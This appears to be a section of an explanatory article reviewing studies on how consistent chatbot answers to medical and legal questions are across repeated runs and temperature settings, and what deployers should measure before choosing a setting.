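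Newer models are more consistent, but their advice still changes. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots the same 150 questions about breathing problems twice (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Doctors counted two answers as consistent if a patient would do the same thing after reading either one. By that standard, 94% of answer pairs were consistent for ChatGPT-5.5, 89% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85% for Grok 4.1. The share of acceptable answers barely changed between rounds, falling from 88% to 87% for ChatGPT-5.5. The rounds were several days apart and the websites gave no control over temperature, so some of the changes could come from updates rather than sampling.

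Advice on mental health may vary more. *Large language models for late-life depression* compared 30 pairs of repeated answers per chatbot. The advice differed in a clinically meaningful way or contradicted itself in 3 pairs for ChatGPT, 5 for Gemini and 8 for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

The changes were even more frequent when the models had to choose a cancer treatment. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) used 107 real cases of pancreatic, bile duct and related cancers that a hospital's specialists had discussed together. They gave each case to four models four times, at the chat websites' default settings. The models had to choose from five options, such as surgery or chemotherapy, so differences in wording didn't count as changes.

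| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | First answer matched the specialists | Most common answer matched the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

The model that looks best changes from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro when a user asks four times instead of once. The last column leaves out the 5 to 10 cases per model in which two or more options tied for most common. The specialists' decision is also an imperfect standard, because experts can reasonably disagree about these cancers.

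None of these studies changed the temperature. Jarrett and colleagues did, and when the model had the examination findings, a lower temperature clearly helped. The table shows how often it put the correct diagnosis first:

| Case | With examination, T = 0 | With examination, T = 1 | Without examination, T = 0 | Without examination, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bile duct infection (ascending cholangitis) | 100% | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |
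| Severe thyroid failure (myxedema coma) | 100% | 98.4% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Fungal meningitis | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 82.8% |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 100% | 89.4% | 50% | 48% |

For the bile duct infection, whether about three patients in ten got the wrong leading diagnosis depended on the temperature. Jarrett and colleagues recommend low temperatures for clinical tools based on this evidence. The result is convincing for these cases, but the researchers tested only four, each chosen because it had one clear diagnosis, and they didn't test a reasoning model.

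A temperature of 0 did much less to make answers to legal questions consistent. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from US appeals cases in which a judge had dissented. Each question gave the facts and both sides' arguments, and asked which party should win. They sent every question 20 times to each of three models at temperature 0, fixing the random seed where they could. The answer varied between runs on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5.

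A question counted if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest, so these percentages overstate how often two people would get different winners. Still, the changes were substantive. A legal expert who read pairs of opposing answers found no unsound analysis, only that the model had given more weight to one side's argument in one run and to the other's in the next. The models wrote a long analysis before answering, which gives small numerical differences between runs many chances to change the conclusion.

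Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which ran at a fixed temperature of 1, on 50 of the questions. Its answers changed on 28% of them, with a margin of error of 12 points. That rate is probably lower than GPT-4o's at temperature 0, so the choice of model can matter more than the setting.

Medical liability cases, which combine both fields, show a similar pattern. *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* asked chatbots for expert opinions and found conflicting conclusions in 5 of 27 groups of repeated requests. Four of those five groups involved the most complex cases, where a court would most want outside help.

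### Mistakes that repeat

The right-hand half of the table of emergency cases shows the danger of judging a setting by its consistency. Without the examination findings, GPT-4o at temperature 0 never put thyroid failure first in 250 runs, but included it among the three possibilities every time. At temperature 1, it put thyroid failure first in 23 of the 250 runs, but left it off the list in 43. The best setting for this patient therefore depends on whether the product shows one diagnosis or three.

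Without the examination, the bile duct infection never appeared on the list at any temperature. A higher temperature can produce a correct answer only if the model already gives that answer a realistic probability.

Some models repeat their mistakes even at a temperature of 1. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) asked 22 OpenAI models whether people with various symptoms needed emergency care, an ordinary appointment or no care. They ran each of 45 cases ten times at that temperature. On each case, GPT-4.5-preview was right either all ten times or never. It never answered that someone needed no care, so it was wrong in every run of the 13 cases where doctors thought that was the correct answer.

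The reasoning model o4-mini-high was far less consistent than GPT-4.5-preview, with a mix of right and wrong answers on 20 of the 45 cases. This was partly because it sometimes correctly advised people to stay home, which it did 48% of the time when staying home was safe. GPT-4.5-preview sent everyone to a doctor, but someone who chose between the two models by consistency alone would still pick it.

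In Jo and colleagues' study, specialists chose chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 cancer patients and surgery for 25. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would be perfectly consistent and match the specialists 72% of the time, about as often as the best models, but it would fail all 25 surgery patients.

The breathing questions suggest that when current chatbots give bad advice, they usually give bad advice again if asked the same question a second time. The published agreement figures imply that roughly 15 of the 18 questions ChatGPT-5.5 answered unacceptably in the first round got another unacceptable answer in the second. For the other two chatbots, the share was about three-quarters. Xiao, Liao and colleagues warn that two consistent answers can both be unsafe.

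Averaging a model's repeated numerical answers also doesn't remove an error they share. In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate how much of each of 153 photographs showed burned skin, five times per model, using the default settings of the chat websites. Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest and lowest estimates for a photograph were typically 25 percentage points apart. Averaging the five estimates reduced the model's average error only from 18.8 to 17.8 points, because it overestimated the burn in nearly every photograph. Multiplying the averaged estimates by a single correction factor cut the error to about 8 points.

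Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent and most accurate of the three models, so consistency and accuracy can occur together. Averaging its five answers removed only 7% of its squared error because they were already close to one another.

These errors matter because doctors use burn size to calculate how much fluid a patient needs. One standard formula gives 4 mL per kilogram of body weight for each percent of the body's surface that is burned, so each percentage point of error changes an 80 kg adult's first-day fluid by 320 mL. The models' estimates were off by 1.6 to 2.0 points on average, or about 500 to 640 mL, though nobody used them to treat a patient.

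### What this means for one patient or litigant

A lower temperature does no harm to someone who sees one answer if it only removes differences in wording, and it usually helps if it stops a recommendation that is correct most of the time from changing. That person is worst off when the lower temperature makes the model give the same wrong answer every time. The chance of getting the right answer drops to zero, and nothing on the screen shows that the model could have answered differently. Asking again or comparing answers with another patient only makes the mistake look more certain. If the hospital reviews its records, it will find that the system treats every such patient the same way.

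Variation at least lets users discover some mistakes. At a temperature of 1, someone who asked GPT-4o about the thyroid case ten times, leaving out the examination, would have a 62% chance of seeing the correct diagnosis ranked first at least once. But most patients who asked once would still see a wrong diagnosis ranked first, so they benefit only if the product samples several answers or a doctor repeats the question.

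Random variation also means that people with identical cases can get different treatment for no reason. With the examination findings and a temperature of 1, there would be a 42% chance that only one of two patients with the same bile duct infection got the correct leading diagnosis. Two litigants with identical files would have the same chance of getting different answers if a model favors one side in 14 of 20 runs. Courts take this problem seriously. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from office after he settled a child custody case by tossing a coin.

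Fixing the output would stop the model from switching sides between runs in the legal example, but it wouldn't make the chosen side right. On 447 of the 500 questions, Claude 3.5 named the same winner in all 20 runs. The published totals imply that it agreed with the real court on only 48% to 59% of those, where guessing would give 50%. This is a harsh test, because courts can be wrong and the judges had split on these cases. Even so, the model's consistency gives a litigant almost no reason to trust its answer.

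*Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, says that identical questions should get identical answers, but also that several answers may be defensible when the law allows more than one approach. If so, a fixed output hides from the user that the other side has a good argument. A lawyer preparing a case would want to see both arguments. A judge has to choose one and give reasons for it, which neither a random draw nor a temperature setting can supply.

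### What to measure before choosing a setting

A deployer needs test cases with known answers that resemble the ones it handles, including some with missing information. It should run each case repeatedly at every setting it might use, then count how many the system gets right every time, wrong every time, or right only sometimes, as Kopka and colleagues did.

Lowering the temperature can leave average accuracy unchanged while increasing the number of mistakes that repeating the question won't reveal. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a system is always right on 70 of 100 cases, always wrong on 10, and right 70% of the time on the other 20. Its average accuracy is 84%. If a lower temperature makes it always right on 14 of those 20 cases and always wrong on the other 6, its accuracy is still 84%, but it is now always wrong on 16 cases instead of 10.

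Averages can also hide instability. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, GPT-5.1 had a middling average score over 54 medical cases and three rounds, but its score on one case varied by 11 points out of 15. The deployer therefore has to compare repeated answers to each case, and doctors or lawyers have to decide which differences would affect what someone does.

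Anyone choosing among repeated answers also has to decide which mistakes are worse. Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of ten answers raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average, while taking the majority answer made no real difference. But their test set had only two emergencies, and this rule could send someone with a heart attack home. The researchers advise patients not to use it.

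Small temperature changes near 0 may not need much testing. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, diagnoses at temperatures of 0 and 0.1 matched in 97.5% of 1,536 comparisons, and some of the remaining differences may come from variation that occurs even at 0. It is more suspicious when a large change has no effect. *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* reports nearly identical accuracy at temperatures of 0 and 1, which could mean that temperature doesn't matter for this task or that the service ignored the setting.

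A deployer that sends uncertain cases to a person has to test how many runs to compare. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* used agreement among repeated runs to decide which diagnoses a doctor should review. With three runs per case and a strict threshold, about 52% of cases skipped review, and 97.5% of those diagnoses were correct. With ten runs, 46% skipped review and 99.6% were correct, which left one unreviewed error instead of seven. Changing the temperature changed how many cases passed the same threshold.

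The deployer should also check whether better information would help more than a different setting. *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* gave three older GPT models reference material on rare genetic diseases, which roughly halved how much their accuracy varied across temperatures. In Jarrett and colleagues' four cases, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised average accuracy by 11 percentage points with the examination findings and by 2 points without them, while adding the findings at temperature 0 raised it by 50 points.
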